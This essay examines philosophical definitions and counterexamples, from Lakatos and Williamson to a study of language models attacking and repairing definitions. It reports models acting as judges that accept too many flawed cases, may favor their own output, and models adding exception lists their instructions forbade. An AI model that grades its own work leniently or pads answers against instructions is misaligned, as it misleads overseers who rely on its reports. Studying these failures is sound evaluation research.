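Mathematics shows the choices more clearly. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, the conjecture is that for every polyhedron:

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners (V), 12 edges (E) and 6 faces (F), so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that treats the solid as a hollow rubber shell. We cut out one face, stretch the rest flat, and draw lines across the faces until they are all triangles. We then remove the triangles one at a time, without changing V − E + F, until one is left. For a single triangle the result is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

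A pupil then describes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. The class tries several responses.

Delta refuses to call the counterexamples polyhedra and adds a clause to the definition of "polyhedron" each time a new one appears. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*. Another pupil, Alpha, mockingly suggests defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the conjecture true by definition and leave nothing to investigate. Polemarchus did something similar with the word "due".

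Beta accepts the counterexamples and lists them as exceptions. The conjecture now covers all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. The teacher mentions two pyramids joined along an edge, and Beta adds "multiple structure" to the list. But nothing shows the list is complete. Beta then restricts the conjecture to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This version may be safer, but it probably leaves out many solids that fit the formula.

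The teacher instead looks for the step in the proof that failed. A picture frame with one face removed will not stretch flat, so the teacher makes that step a condition, and the formula now covers only polyhedra that stretch flat once a face is removed. This condition also excludes the hollow cube and the joined pyramids. But a small cube sitting on a larger one does stretch flat, and it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The face around the small cube's base is a ring, and one line across a ring doesn't cut it in two, so the step that divides faces into triangles fails. The teacher makes that step a condition as well.

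Sometimes the failed step was never stated. Currie, discussing Lakatos's method, explains that if a counterexample to the conclusion satisfies all the stated premises, the proof must depend on a hidden premise, which then becomes a condition of the theorem.

This carries over to philosophical definitions only loosely, because they don't come with proofs. But people usually have some reason for thinking their conditions are sufficient, and we can ask which part of that reason the counterexample undermines. The justification condition was there to exclude lucky guesses. It does so reliably only if what justifies a belief is connected to its truth, and in Gettier's cases there is no such connection. Requiring a causal link, or a belief that could not easily have been false, can be seen as an attempt to state the missing condition. But without a proof in which to find the faulty step, it is much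 harder to tell whether anyone has stated that condition correctly.

### Williamson's charge of overfitting

The counterexamples discussed so far have been genuine, but Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, warns of "fool's counterexamples", which only seem to refute a theory. People judge cases with quick mental rules that are mostly reliable, but when a rule fails, it may fail for nearly everyone, in which case asking more people won't reveal the mistake. If philosophers permanently abandon a theory after one apparent counterexample, a single mistake of this kind can make them reject a true theory.

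Repairing the theory to fit every verdict has its own danger, which *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), also by Williamson, explains with an analogy from science. Given n measurements, some polynomial with n adjustable numbers always passes exactly through all of them, including the mistaken ones. Suppose the truth is y = x, but we measure y as 0, 1 and 3 when x is 0, 1 and 2, so the last measurement is too high by 1. The curve y = ½x² + ½x fits all three points perfectly, but at x = 10 it predicts 55 instead of 10. The best straight line misses every point slightly and predicts about 15. Scientists call fitting a model to the errors in the data *overfitting*, and they guard against it by preferring models with few adjustable numbers.

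Williamson thinks that philosophers have overfitted their definitions. They added an "or" when a definition was too narrow and an "and" when it was too broad, but the results kept failing on new cases. He also doubts that such definitions could describe ordinary speakers' concepts, because people apply "know" easily, whereas working out whether a long definition fits a case is like a lawyer's task of applying a complicated statute.

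Williamson still doubts Weatherson's suggestion that knowledge might be justified true belief after all. He argues that anyone defending that view would have to identify the faulty mental rule, show independently that people use it, show that it produces the usual verdict on Gettier cases, and explain why "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief. He knows of no promising attempt. He also has objections that don't rely on Gettier cases. For example, we explain what animals and young children do by what they know, but it seems out of place to ask whether their beliefs are justified. He suspects that overfitting hasn't kept philosophers from finding a correct definition of knowledge or causation, because there was none of the kind they wanted.

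A defender of long definitions can reply that some concepts are complex. For example, one kind of first cousin once removed is someone whose grandparent is a sibling of my parent, and every part of that definition is necessary. Speakers may also follow complicated rules that they can't state, as they do with grammar. Williamson would ask in what sense a definition analyzes people's concept if its structure plays no part in their thinking. That question is fair, but it is a problem for short definitions too. He also accepts that extra complexity is sometimes worthwhile. Around 1960, Saul Kripke added a parameter for "possible worlds" to the models that logicians used, which revolutionized the logic of possibility and necessity.

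Length alone is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. The definition of a cousin once removed works for families that nobody considered when writing it, while the long definitions of knowledge kept failing on new stories. We can check for this difference with *held-out cases*, which are kept from whoever repairs the definition and then used to test the repair.

### One counterexample and three repairs

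The example below, including its cases and scoring rule, is an illustration, not an experimental result. It starts from the definition of "friend" that Drucker and Mahowald gave their models: "A person you like who also likes you".

Maya and her dentist like each other and chat happily at every checkup, but neither has any wish to meet anywhere else. They aren't friends, so the definition is too broad. Here are three ways to repair it:

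- The circular repair adds "in the way friends do".
- The ad hoc repair adds "and who is not your dentist".
- The principled repair adds "and each of you wants the other's company for its own sake". The reason for it is that friends value being together apart from whatever business brings them together.

Someone then applies each version to eight held-out cases, with the word "friend" hidden. The two people like each other in all but the last case.

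| Held-out case | Friends? | No repair | Circular | Ad hoc | Principled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors who eat together weekly for the company | Yes | Right | Undecided | Right | Right |
| Old schoolmates abroad who call each other just to talk | Yes | Right | Undecided | Right | Right |
| Former soldiers who meet once a year and look forward to it | Yes | Right | Undecided | Right | Right |
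| A woman and her dentist who hike together for the company | Yes | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Right |
| A barber and a customer with no wish to meet elsewhere | No | Wrong | Undecided | Wrong | Right |
| Commuters who greet each other but want no more contact | No | Wrong | Undecided | Wrong | Right |
| Pianists who long to spend time together but have never been in touch | No | Wrong | Undecided | Wrong | Wrong |
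| A man and a colleague who can't stand him | No | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The scoring rule counts an undecided case as a mistake and charges for length, with twenty words costing as much as one mistake:

cost = mistakes + 0.05 × words

| | Words | Mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled | 20 | 1 | 2.00 |
| No repair | 8 | 3 | 3.40 |
| Ad hoc | 14 | 4 | 4.70 |
| Circular | 13 | 7 | 7.65 |

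The principled repair scores best despite being the longest. The ad hoc repair scores worse than no repair at all, because it wrongly excludes the hiking dentist and corrects none of the other mistakes. The ranking depends partly on the penalty for length. If each word counted for more than a sixth of a mistake, leaving the definition alone would score better, and there is no obviously correct penalty.

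Hiding the concept's name matters even more, because anyone who knows what a friend is can read "in the way friends do" and get all eight cases right. The circular repair would then have a penalty of only 0.65 and rank first by a wide margin. Held-out cases therefore expose circularity only if the name is hidden from whoever applies the definition.

Counting words is also a crude way to measure complexity. Williamson notes that one can encode many adjustable numbers in a single number, and a repairer could likewise pack a long condition into one invented word. Any such word should be spelled out before the words are counted. The choice of cases also affects which repair does best. The barber and the commuters resemble Maya's dentist, so this set favors a repair that generalizes from him. A set with more strangers like the pianists would favor a repair that requires some shared history. Each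 new round of repair needs new cases, because a repairer who has seen the cases could list them as exceptions.

Drucker and Mahowald did not count how many of the models' repairs were circular or ad hoc. They report that the models often responded to valid counterexamples with "a laundry list of exceptions", although the instructions forbade merely listing them. Their judge model rated definitions for accuracy and conciseness, and a circular repair could do well on both because the judge knew which concept each definition was for. It should be possible to test the models' existing definitions on held-out cases with the defined words hidden.

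## What language models did when asked to attack and repair definitions

Those definitions come from *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, May 2026), the most direct test so far of whether language models can attack and repair definitions. The models often found real faults in simple definitions, but much less often after the first few rounds. Their repairs made the definitions far longer but not noticeably more accurate.

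### How the chains worked

The 20 concepts were ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "weed", "sandwich", "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each, such as "To lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true".

One copy of a model read the concept's name and the current definition, and wrote a concrete, realistic case that the definition would get wrong. Another copy read that case and revised the definition. A third copy then attacked the revised definition, and the chain continued in this way. Each copy saw only the current definition in half of the chains, and also saw every earlier case and repair in the other half.

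Drucker and Mahowald ran two sets of chains:

| | One model with itself | Three models mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Chains | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds per chain | 10 | 50 |
| Attacks and repairs | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Attacks graded by the judge model | 1,200 | 1,800 |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the mixed chains, a model picked at random from the three took each step. The aim was to include several developers rather than models of equal ability, and GPT-5 is much stronger than the other two.

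Graders gave each attack one of four labels. Two were for valid counterexamples, which show that the definition is too broad or too narrow. The other two were for invalid ones, where the definition already handles the case correctly or the case is confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant. Graders had no label for cases they thought reasonable people could disagree about, so they had to call those valid or invalid too.

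Opus 4.5 graded all 3,000 attacks in the last row of the table. Five people (both authors and three philosophy graduate students) also graded 60 of them, three per concept, from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of Opus's chains without history. They didn't know which round a case came from. They also rated each case's importance from 1 (a trivial edge case) to 5 (one that reveals a fundamental flaw).

### The judge accepted twice as many cases as the philosophers

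The five people who graded the 60 cases accepted 32% of them on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Opus disagreed with 108 of their 300 verdicts, and in 96 of those disagreements it accepted a case that the person had rejected.

Opus's rejections of cases deserve much more trust than its acceptances. Human verdicts matched 108 of its 120 rejections (90%), but only 84 of its 180 acceptances (47%).

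Opus and all five people accepted the miserable poker player as a counterexample and rejected the rural neighbor. But Opus also accepted a proposed counterexample to a later definition of "game", in which children play make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game, and the fifth thought it plausible that it is.

Opus's verdict is plausible, since people do talk about games of make-believe, but the reasons it gave were weaker. Besides ordinary usage, it appealed to how developmental psychologists and game theorists use the word. Game theorists use "game" for almost any situation in which people's choices affect each other, including price wars and arms races, so most definitions of "game" would fail if their usage settled the matter.

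The philosophers disagreed among themselves too. One definition of "to accuse" was, roughly, to say that someone did something wrong, and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three philosophers accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought that the mother was accusing the child and that the definition covered this. The fifth pointed out that the definition has two readings. The mother may be saying that the child did something which is in fact wrong, but she doesn't call it wrong. This answer seems the most useful of the five because it explains why the others could disagree.

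Drucker and Mahowald also noticed that Opus nearly always quoted clauses from the definition and suggested improvements, while the people tended to give a quick verdict, such as "classic!", or to say that they weren't sure.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Opus agreed with the majority of the human raters on 68% of the cases. That sounds respectable, but a grader who rejected every case without reading it would have done better, because the majority rejected 72% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two raters agree beyond what chance would give:

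κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To see how it works, take the 68% agreement together with acceptance rates of 32% and 60%. If two raters gave out verdicts at random at those rates, they would both accept 0.32 × 0.60 = 0.192 of the cases and both reject 0.68 × 0.40 = 0.272 of them. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.464, so:

κ = (0.68 − 0.464) / (1 − 0.464) = 0.216 / 0.536 ≈ 0.40

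The grader who rejects everything gets a kappa of exactly 0, because all of that grader's agreement is what chance would give.

Drucker and Mahowald report a kappa of 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.59. Their figure is slightly higher than 0.40 because it compares Opus with the majority verdict on each case, and the majority accepted somewhat fewer cases than the average person did. Only one set of whole numbers fits their published figures:

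| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accepted | 17 | 0 |
| Majority rejected | 19 | 24 |

Opus accepted every case that the majority accepted, and 19 more. People could therefore let Opus discard the cases it rejects and check only the rest. Here, that would have spared them from checking 24 of the 60 cases without losing a good one. But with only 24 rejections to go on, its true rate of missing good cases could easily be several percent.

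Kappa between pairs of human raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, with an average of 0.27. Between Opus and each of the five raters, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, with an average of 0.33. Opus therefore agreed with a typical rater about as well as another philosopher would. Its kappa of 0.42 with the majority verdict doesn't show that it was a better judge than the philosophers, because a majority verdict smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than any one person.

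The five people disagreed partly about how strict to be. The same arithmetic as before shows that they accepted 12, 13, 23, 23 and 25 of the 60 cases. The two strictest agreed on 78% of the cases, but their kappa was only 0.34 because two people who reject most cases will often agree by chance.

Opus accepted 36 cases, far more than even the most generous person, and this matters more than the similar kappas. When a slightly strict philosopher and a slightly lenient one grade together, their differences partly cancel. Nearly all of Opus's errors are toward leniency, so grading more cases wouldn't remove them. Kappa doesn't reflect this because it counts every disagreement alike.

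Opus did better at ranking the cases by importance. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the people's combined ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from 0.23 to 0.52, but combined ratings are again easier to match than one person's.

### Is leniency peculiar to this task?

Model judges are lenient in other fields too. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge model-written feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Opus did fairly well by comparison, rejecting 24 (56%) of the 43 counterexamples that the human majority rejected. *OSReward* (2026) found the same tendency in models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by about three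 to one, and by two to one for the strongest judges.

The wording of a judge's instructions can produce a gap as large as the one between Opus and the philosophers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), researchers gave a judge a few graded examples. The judge's acceptance rate rose to between 20 and 30 points above the human consensus when most of the examples were acceptances, but hardly changed when most were rejections. The 28-point gap for counterexamples might therefore shrink with different instructions, though telling a judge to be strict probably wouldn't be enough.

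Opus was also grading its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared how often models acting as judges wrongly pass their own work and that of unrelated models. They used tasks where a program could check the answer, which left no room for differences of taste. On computer code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.78 times as likely to wrongly pass its own work as work by unrelated models. On a test of following instructions, the ratio was 0.98, which means no preference. They did not test Opus, and neither task is much like judging counterexamples.

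We can't tell how much of Opus's leniency was favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge that accepts its own bad answers may just be poor at spotting bad answers, so researchers need to compare how it treats equally bad answers from another model. The five philosophers graded only cases written by Opus. If they had also graded some from the mixed chains, we could see whether Opus was stricter with those. Until someone does this, any comparison where Opus was the judge and its own cases beat other models' cases deserves some suspicion.

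### The attacks got worse

The judge rated 69% of Opus's first attacks, which targeted the simple human-written definitions, as valid. The rate fell to between 42 and 50% in the next two rounds, and to between 17 and 30% in rounds six through ten. Across whole chains, it was 36%.

In the mixed chains, the rate fell from 48% for the first attack to 9% for the fiftieth. Drucker and Mahowald compare the overall rate in these chains, 21%, with Opus's 36%, and suggest that Opus did better because it is more capable or because mixing models did harm. But the mixed chains were five times as long, and the rate falls as a chain goes on, so their overall rate would be lower even if the models were equally good. Comparing first attacks is fairer because every chain for a concept started from the same definition. Opus's rate was still higher there, at 69% compared with 48%, but Opus judged its own attacks.

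Some of these figures seem inconsistent. The mixed chains have validity rates of 16.7% with history and 18.0% without. The two groups had equal numbers of chains, so their average should be about 17%, not 21%. Perhaps the two calculations weighted the early rounds differently. The judge's 60% acceptance rate on the cases that people graded is also surprisingly high compared with its rates for the chains as a whole. The difference could be due to chance if "round 1" means the first attack, but probably isn't if it means the second. Neither problem changes the main finding, because validity falls steeply in both sets of chains.

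Halving all the judge's figures would be a mistake, even though people accepted about half as many cases as Opus did, because Opus was not equally lenient throughout. On the cases people graded, Opus accepted 19 of the 43 that the majority rejected, which is 44%. At that rate, it would have accepted at least 44% of the late attacks even if every one of them was bad, but it accepted only 17 to 30%. It must therefore have accepted bad cases less often among the late attacks, perhaps because their flaws were more obvious. Drucker and Mahowald reasonably treat the judge's rates as upper bounds on what people would accept, but nobody knows how much lower the human rates would be.

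A falling rate could mean that the definitions had improved or that the attackers had run out of ideas. If a definition were perfect by round six, a model told to attack it would score 0% however good it was at philosophy, because there would be no valid counterexample to find. One way to find out would be to give the late definitions to philosophers and see whether they can find counterexamples that the models missed.

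The fixed number of rounds makes this worse, since a model had to produce an attack whether or not it had a good one.

### Some concepts were easier to attack

Validity varied a great deal between concepts. These are the four highest and four lowest rates in Opus's chains, each based on 60 attacks:

| Easiest to attack | Valid | Hardest to attack | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 55% | Mistake | 12% |
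| To forgive | 52% | To cheat | 15% |
| Weed | 48% | To decide | 22% |
| Friend | 47% | Expert | 23% |

A concept that was easy to attack in one chain tended to be easy in all six of its chains, with or without history. Drucker and Mahowald take this as a sign that the rates reflect properties of the concepts rather than just noise.

They are probably right that it isn't noise, but the six chains for each concept also share a starting definition. If Drucker happened to write a good definition of "mistake" and a careless one of "neighbor", every chain for "mistake" would look harder to attack than the chains for "neighbor". To separate the effect of the concept from that of its first definition, someone would have to run chains from several starting definitions of each concept.

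A low rate also doesn't mean that a concept has a good definition. "Expert" was among the hardest concepts to attack, yet its definition kept changing from round to round. It was probably hard to attack because the word is vague enough for a definition to cover almost any case on a generous reading, as happened with "close proximity" and the rural neighbor. The changes to the definition can't explain the low rate, since each attack was on the version that the model had just read.

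### The repairs made definitions longer

In the mixed chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The judge also rated definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and conciseness. Accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising, while conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. Seeing the history of the chain made little difference.

That last result is surprising, because a model that can see every earlier case should at least be able to avoid repeating an attack or undoing a repair. But the history may also have been a bad example, since in the later rounds it consisted mostly of weak attacks, each followed by a repair made as if the attack were serious.

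Every attack led to a repair, even if the attack was invalid. Opus rated 64% of the attacks in its own chains as invalid, so about six of the repairs in a typical ten-round chain responded to a problem that didn't exist. For example, a model that has to repair the definition of "neighbor" because of the rural family might add "or, where homes are far apart, the nearest household". This makes the definition longer, but anyone who already understood "close" sensibly would apply it to the same cases as before.

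Many systems in which models improve their own work use a similar loop, in which one model criticizes and another revises. Drucker and Mahowald point out that such a loop depends on the critic reliably finding errors. In their chains, the critic often couldn't, and when it did find a real error, the repairer often just added an exception.

One possible improvement is to have the judge check each attack before it goes to the repairer, since the same model that wrote the bad attacks rejected most of them when it acted as judge. The repairer would still get some bad cases, because the judge is lenient, but it would get fewer. This wouldn't help with the exceptions that models add in response to good cases.

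The definitions may also be long because models treat length as a sign of quality, as Drucker and Mahowald suggest. Other researchers have found this tendency in model judges. If so, correcting it might help. This would also explain why conciseness fell so far when rated accuracy wasn't improving. The suggestion is hard to test with these chains, since a model that kept responding to false problems would produce long definitions even if it rated short ones higher.

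To see what was changing inside the definitions, Drucker and Mahowald had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list 12 to 16 separate conditions for each concept and mark which ones each definition in Opus's chains required. One condition for "expert", understanding the principles of a field as opposed to just knowing a lot about it, appeared or disappeared about four times per chain. By contrast, almost every chain for "to forgive" required giving up resentment.

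Conditions that come and go suggest that the repairs weren't building on each other. Either dropping the requirement that an expert understand principles or adding it again must have been a mistake. But some of the changes may come from the marking, because Claude had to count implicit conditions, and a small change of wording could affect whether it detected one.

The evidence about repairs is weaker than the evidence about attacks because no person rated the repaired definitions. The word counts are reliable, but the claim that accuracy stopped improving depends only on Opus's ratings, and their five-point scale could easily miss small improvements. The study therefore shows that the models' definitions became long and unwieldy, but not how well the long definitions fit the concepts.

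### Would philosophers have done better?

Drucker and Mahowald think that human philosophers, unlike the models, produce better definitions over long periods of work. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would require people to play under the same rules, which their study did not test.

People might not do much better. After Gettier, philosophers spent decades repairing the definition of knowledge without agreeing on one, even though they had advantages that the models lacked. They could work on one case for months, publish only the good cases, and ignore objections that didn't deserve a reply. Someone who had to produce ten counterexamples in an afternoon, and repair the definition after each, might well end up with a long list of exceptions too.

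The human raters' 32% acceptance rate for Opus's cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. We don't know what share of cases written by graduate students the five raters would have accepted without knowing who wrote them. If they would have accepted 90%, Opus did badly, but if they would have accepted only 40%, the raters were strict and Opus did nearly as well as the students.

The results are also getting old. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since, but nobody appears to have rerun the chains with them. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) found that models with greater general capability also rate philosophical criticisms more like experts do, which is some reason to expect a different result. Better judgment might mean fewer bad attacks, though it wouldn't necessarily stop a repairer from adding exceptions.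 The figures for the mixed chains are an even weaker guide to current models, because two of the three models were already well behind the best when the study came out.

### Carnap's robot

Another way to test a definition is to apply it to many things that people have already classified and look for mismatches. Allen (2023) did this with GPT-4 in *Conceptual Engineering Using Large Language Models*. Conceptual engineering is the attempt to design better concepts. Allen wanted a tool to help philosophers check proposed definitions.

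GPT-4 first reads the name of a concept, a definition of it and a short description of an item. Using only what the definition states, it argues that the item does or doesn't meet the definition. It then reads its own argument and answers "positive" or "negative". It must answer "negative" if it doesn't have enough information to be sure.

Allen tested three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman". For each concept he took 50 examples and 50 non-examples from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, and used their Wikipedia summaries as descriptions. GPT-4's answers matched Wikidata's labels very closely, with kappas from 0.92 to 0.96. Allen judged that Wikidata, not GPT-4, was wrong in 12 of the 18 mismatches across the six definitions. For example, Wikidata listed one object as a planet, but its Wikipedia summary called it a brown dwarf, which is a different kind of body.

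These kappas are far higher than those for the counterexamples, but the task was much easier. Most items were clear cases, whereas a good counterexample is usually a case that the author of the definition overlooked. Also, Allen alone decided which side was at fault in each mismatch.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 did not apply one definition of "planet" strictly. The International Astronomical Union's definition, adopted on 24 August 2006, requires a planet to orbit the Sun. The Sun has eight planets, so most of the 50 examples from Wikidata should have failed this condition, but GPT-4 accepted 49 of them. Kappa was 0.96, as high as for any definition in the study. It would have been about 0.16 at best if GPT-4 had applied the definition strictly.

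So GPT-4 can't have been applying the definition as written. It may have interpreted "the Sun" as "a star", as a charitable person would, or relied on prior information about planets. Either way, this hid a real fault in the definition. If the definition is meant to cover all planets, planets of other stars are excellent counterexamples, and a method for finding mismatches should have found dozens of them. GPT-4 mentioned this problem only as a second reason for rejecting the brown dwarf.

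Something similar probably happened with "woman". One definition, by the philosopher Sally Haslanger, roughly requires that society subordinate a person because people take her to have certain female bodily features. Short biographies rarely include this information, so GPT-4 should often have answered "negative", but it accepted 48 of the 50 women. It rejected Waltraud Klasnic, a former governor of the Austrian state of Styria, because her description did not establish that she met all the conditions. Allen counts this as a mistake, and GPT-4 did misread one clause of the definition. But this answer must have followed the instructions better than many of the 48 acceptances did.

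In *Carnap's Robot Redux* (2024), Allen presents the method as a way to build a robot that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap imagined in 1955. In Allen's version, an investigator gives the robot a definition and a description of something, and asks whether the thing fits the definition. Carnap's robot instead received a word, because the investigator wanted to discover what the robot meant by it. Carnap's robot could also abstain and answer questions about things that don't exist, such as unicorns.

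The difference suggests a better way to look for counterexamples. A model could judge each description twice, once given only the word "planet" and once given only the definition, with the word hidden. Any description that gets two different answers may be a counterexample. Since the descriptions needn't be of real things, the same test could check whether the definition really includes or excludes the invented cases in Drucker and Mahowald's chains, as the attacker claims.

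## Scoring counterexamples against expert judgment

Someone has to judge whether the counterexamples a model finds are good. Drucker and Mahowald used philosophers' judgments as the standard. Opus accepted 60% of the cases and the philosophers only 32%, so Opus seemed too lenient. This assumes that philosophers are good at judging cases, which other philosophers dispute.

### Do philosophers judge cases better than other people?

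The dispute began with surveys in which ordinary people's verdicts changed with things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which they read two stories. Many philosophers replied that only expert verdicts count, a position known as the *expertise defense*. They argued that physicists don't poll the public about physics, and that years of training ought to make a philosopher better at applying a concept to a tricky case.

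Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two things philosophical expertise could mean. Philosophers might be masters, whose verdicts are far better than other people's, or they might only be harder to mislead. Mastery is visible in chess, where a player rated 2400 loses to a typical club player, rated 1800, in about 0.6% of games.

Horvath finds no such gap in philosophy. One survey used a story by Saul Kripke in which the mathematician Kurt Gödel stole his famous theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. Kripke thought the name "Gödel" would still refer to the thief. About 84% of philosophers of language agreed, as did 77% of laypeople. In a study of six other thought experiments, philosophers and laypeople differed significantly on only three.

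This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a master can't do better than others on a case that nearly everyone gets right. The evidence about irrelevant influences is more worrying. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas affected the judgments of specialists in ethics as much as those of laypeople, and making them reflect first didn't help. People whose answer depends on the order must be wrong in at least one of the orders, whatever the right answer is. Specialists do resist some influences. In one experiment, describing people as "killed" or "saved" made no difference to their answers, but other changes of wording did. Horvath concludes that the special expertise is largely a myth.

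In a 2023 study, researchers at the University of Warsaw tested the effect of training more directly. They followed 226 undergraduates, some studying philosophy and others, the comparison group, studying cognitive science. The students judged the same ten cases up to seven times, from the start of their first semester to the autumn after their final year. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which the researchers counted as positive for a "yes" and negative for a "no", so scores ran from −5 to +5.

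The largest changes came in the first semester, when the philosophy students discussed Gettier cases and fake barns in class. Their average score for whether the person in the Gettier case had knowledge fell by 1.6 points, while the comparison group's stayed about the same. The philosophy students' average answer about the driver in the fake barn case changed from "knows" to "doesn't know".

The philosophy students' answers changed much less on a third case about knowledge, which the course did not cover. In this case, a device in a man's head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know the device is there. If the students had learned a general skill of judging knowledge, their answers to this case should have changed too. The Warsaw researchers think it more likely that the students adopted the verdicts their teachers endorsed.

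They may be right, but the results would look the same if students changed their minds because they heard a good explanation of why Smith doesn't know. The temperature case is also more controversial than Gettier's, so it is less clear which way a skilled judge's answer should shift. The study can't rule out a skill that takes longer than an undergraduate degree to develop. Still, it suggests that philosophers' agreement about famous cases is poor evidence that they would judge new ones reliably.

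Prinzing and Vazquez reach a similar conclusion about philosophy's wider benefits. On average, philosophers reason more logically than other people and are more reflective and open-minded, but there is little evidence that studying philosophy made them so. The cause matters to universities, but much less to anyone hiring graders, because a careful reader is just as useful whether or not she learned the skill from philosophy.

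The surveys are mostly about whether a verdict on a case is right, but much of a grader's job is reading carefully to work out what the definition implies. Philosophers probably do have an advantage at this. In the study of six thought experiments, they were somewhat better than laypeople at tasks such as telling which details of a story mattered. So it seems reasonable to trust philosophers about what a definition implies, but to give their verdicts on cases only a little extra weight.

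Horvath recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts, even when they have strong intuitions. Graders could do this too, by writing down a reason that other people can check.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

The fullest published scheme for grading philosophical criticism relies on a similar idea. Cooper and colleagues observe that people who will never agree about utilitarianism can often agree about whether a particular objection to it is good. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short texts that take a position, critiques of those positions, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The topics include ethics, decision theory and AI safety.

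One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise is only about what someone believes, which is an ordinary fact. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since calling all of her beliefs true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this one between 0.95 and 1.

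The first version, from September 2025, had 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. By August 2026 it had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique succeed against those claims? |
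| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Some of the detailed rules would suit counterexamples well. If a position is ambiguous, raters should mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique is weakest. This would rule out the rural family offered as a counterexample to "close proximity" in the definition of "neighbor". If a critique claims that a verdict is intuitive, the rater should combine her own reaction with a guess about what most people would think, which is a sensible precaution if experts are no better than other people at judging cases.

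The centrality rule would also need changing, since a critique can lose marks under it for finding only special cases where the conclusion fails. That is fair when the conclusion is that approval voting is a good system, which could still be true if the system occasionally went wrong. But a single exception refutes a definition, however odd the case, so an LMCA rater might give a valid counterexample a low mark just because it is unusual.

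### Why strength and centrality go together

Cooper and colleagues found that raters often couldn't agree on how to divide a critique's faults between strength and centrality, even when they agreed on how good it was. Suppose someone objects that approval voting fails a certain test, and that any decent voting system must pass it. The system really does fail the test, but the test isn't important. One rater could say that the critique attacks the whole position, but weakly. Another could say that it succeeds completely against a claim that hardly matters:

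| | Centrality | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second rater | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the two numbers removes the disagreement. The product is also roughly the share of the position that the critique refutes. If a critique has a product of 0.2, a reader who found the position completely convincing should become a fifth less confident in it. Cooper and colleagues therefore never score a model on either number alone.

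### Measuring a judge's mistakes

To test a model as a judge, Cooper and colleagues compare its overall ratings with an expert's. They can't just measure how far apart the ratings are, because a model that understood nothing could do fairly well by always giving the average mark. One of their measures therefore looks only at how the model ranks critiques of the same position. If the expert rates critique i above critique j, with ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the model's loss on that pair is:

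- 0 if it also ranks i above j,
- (rᵢ − rⱼ)/2 if it rates them equally,
- rᵢ − rⱼ if it ranks j above i.

The *weighted ranking error* is the average loss over all pairs of critiques for a position, averaged again over positions. For example, take three attempts to refute the definition "A game is an activity done for fun", with invented ratings:

| Case | Expert | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
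| A professional poker player who hates playing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Friends who stop enjoying a chess match but finish it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A man who finds chess dull and never plays | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

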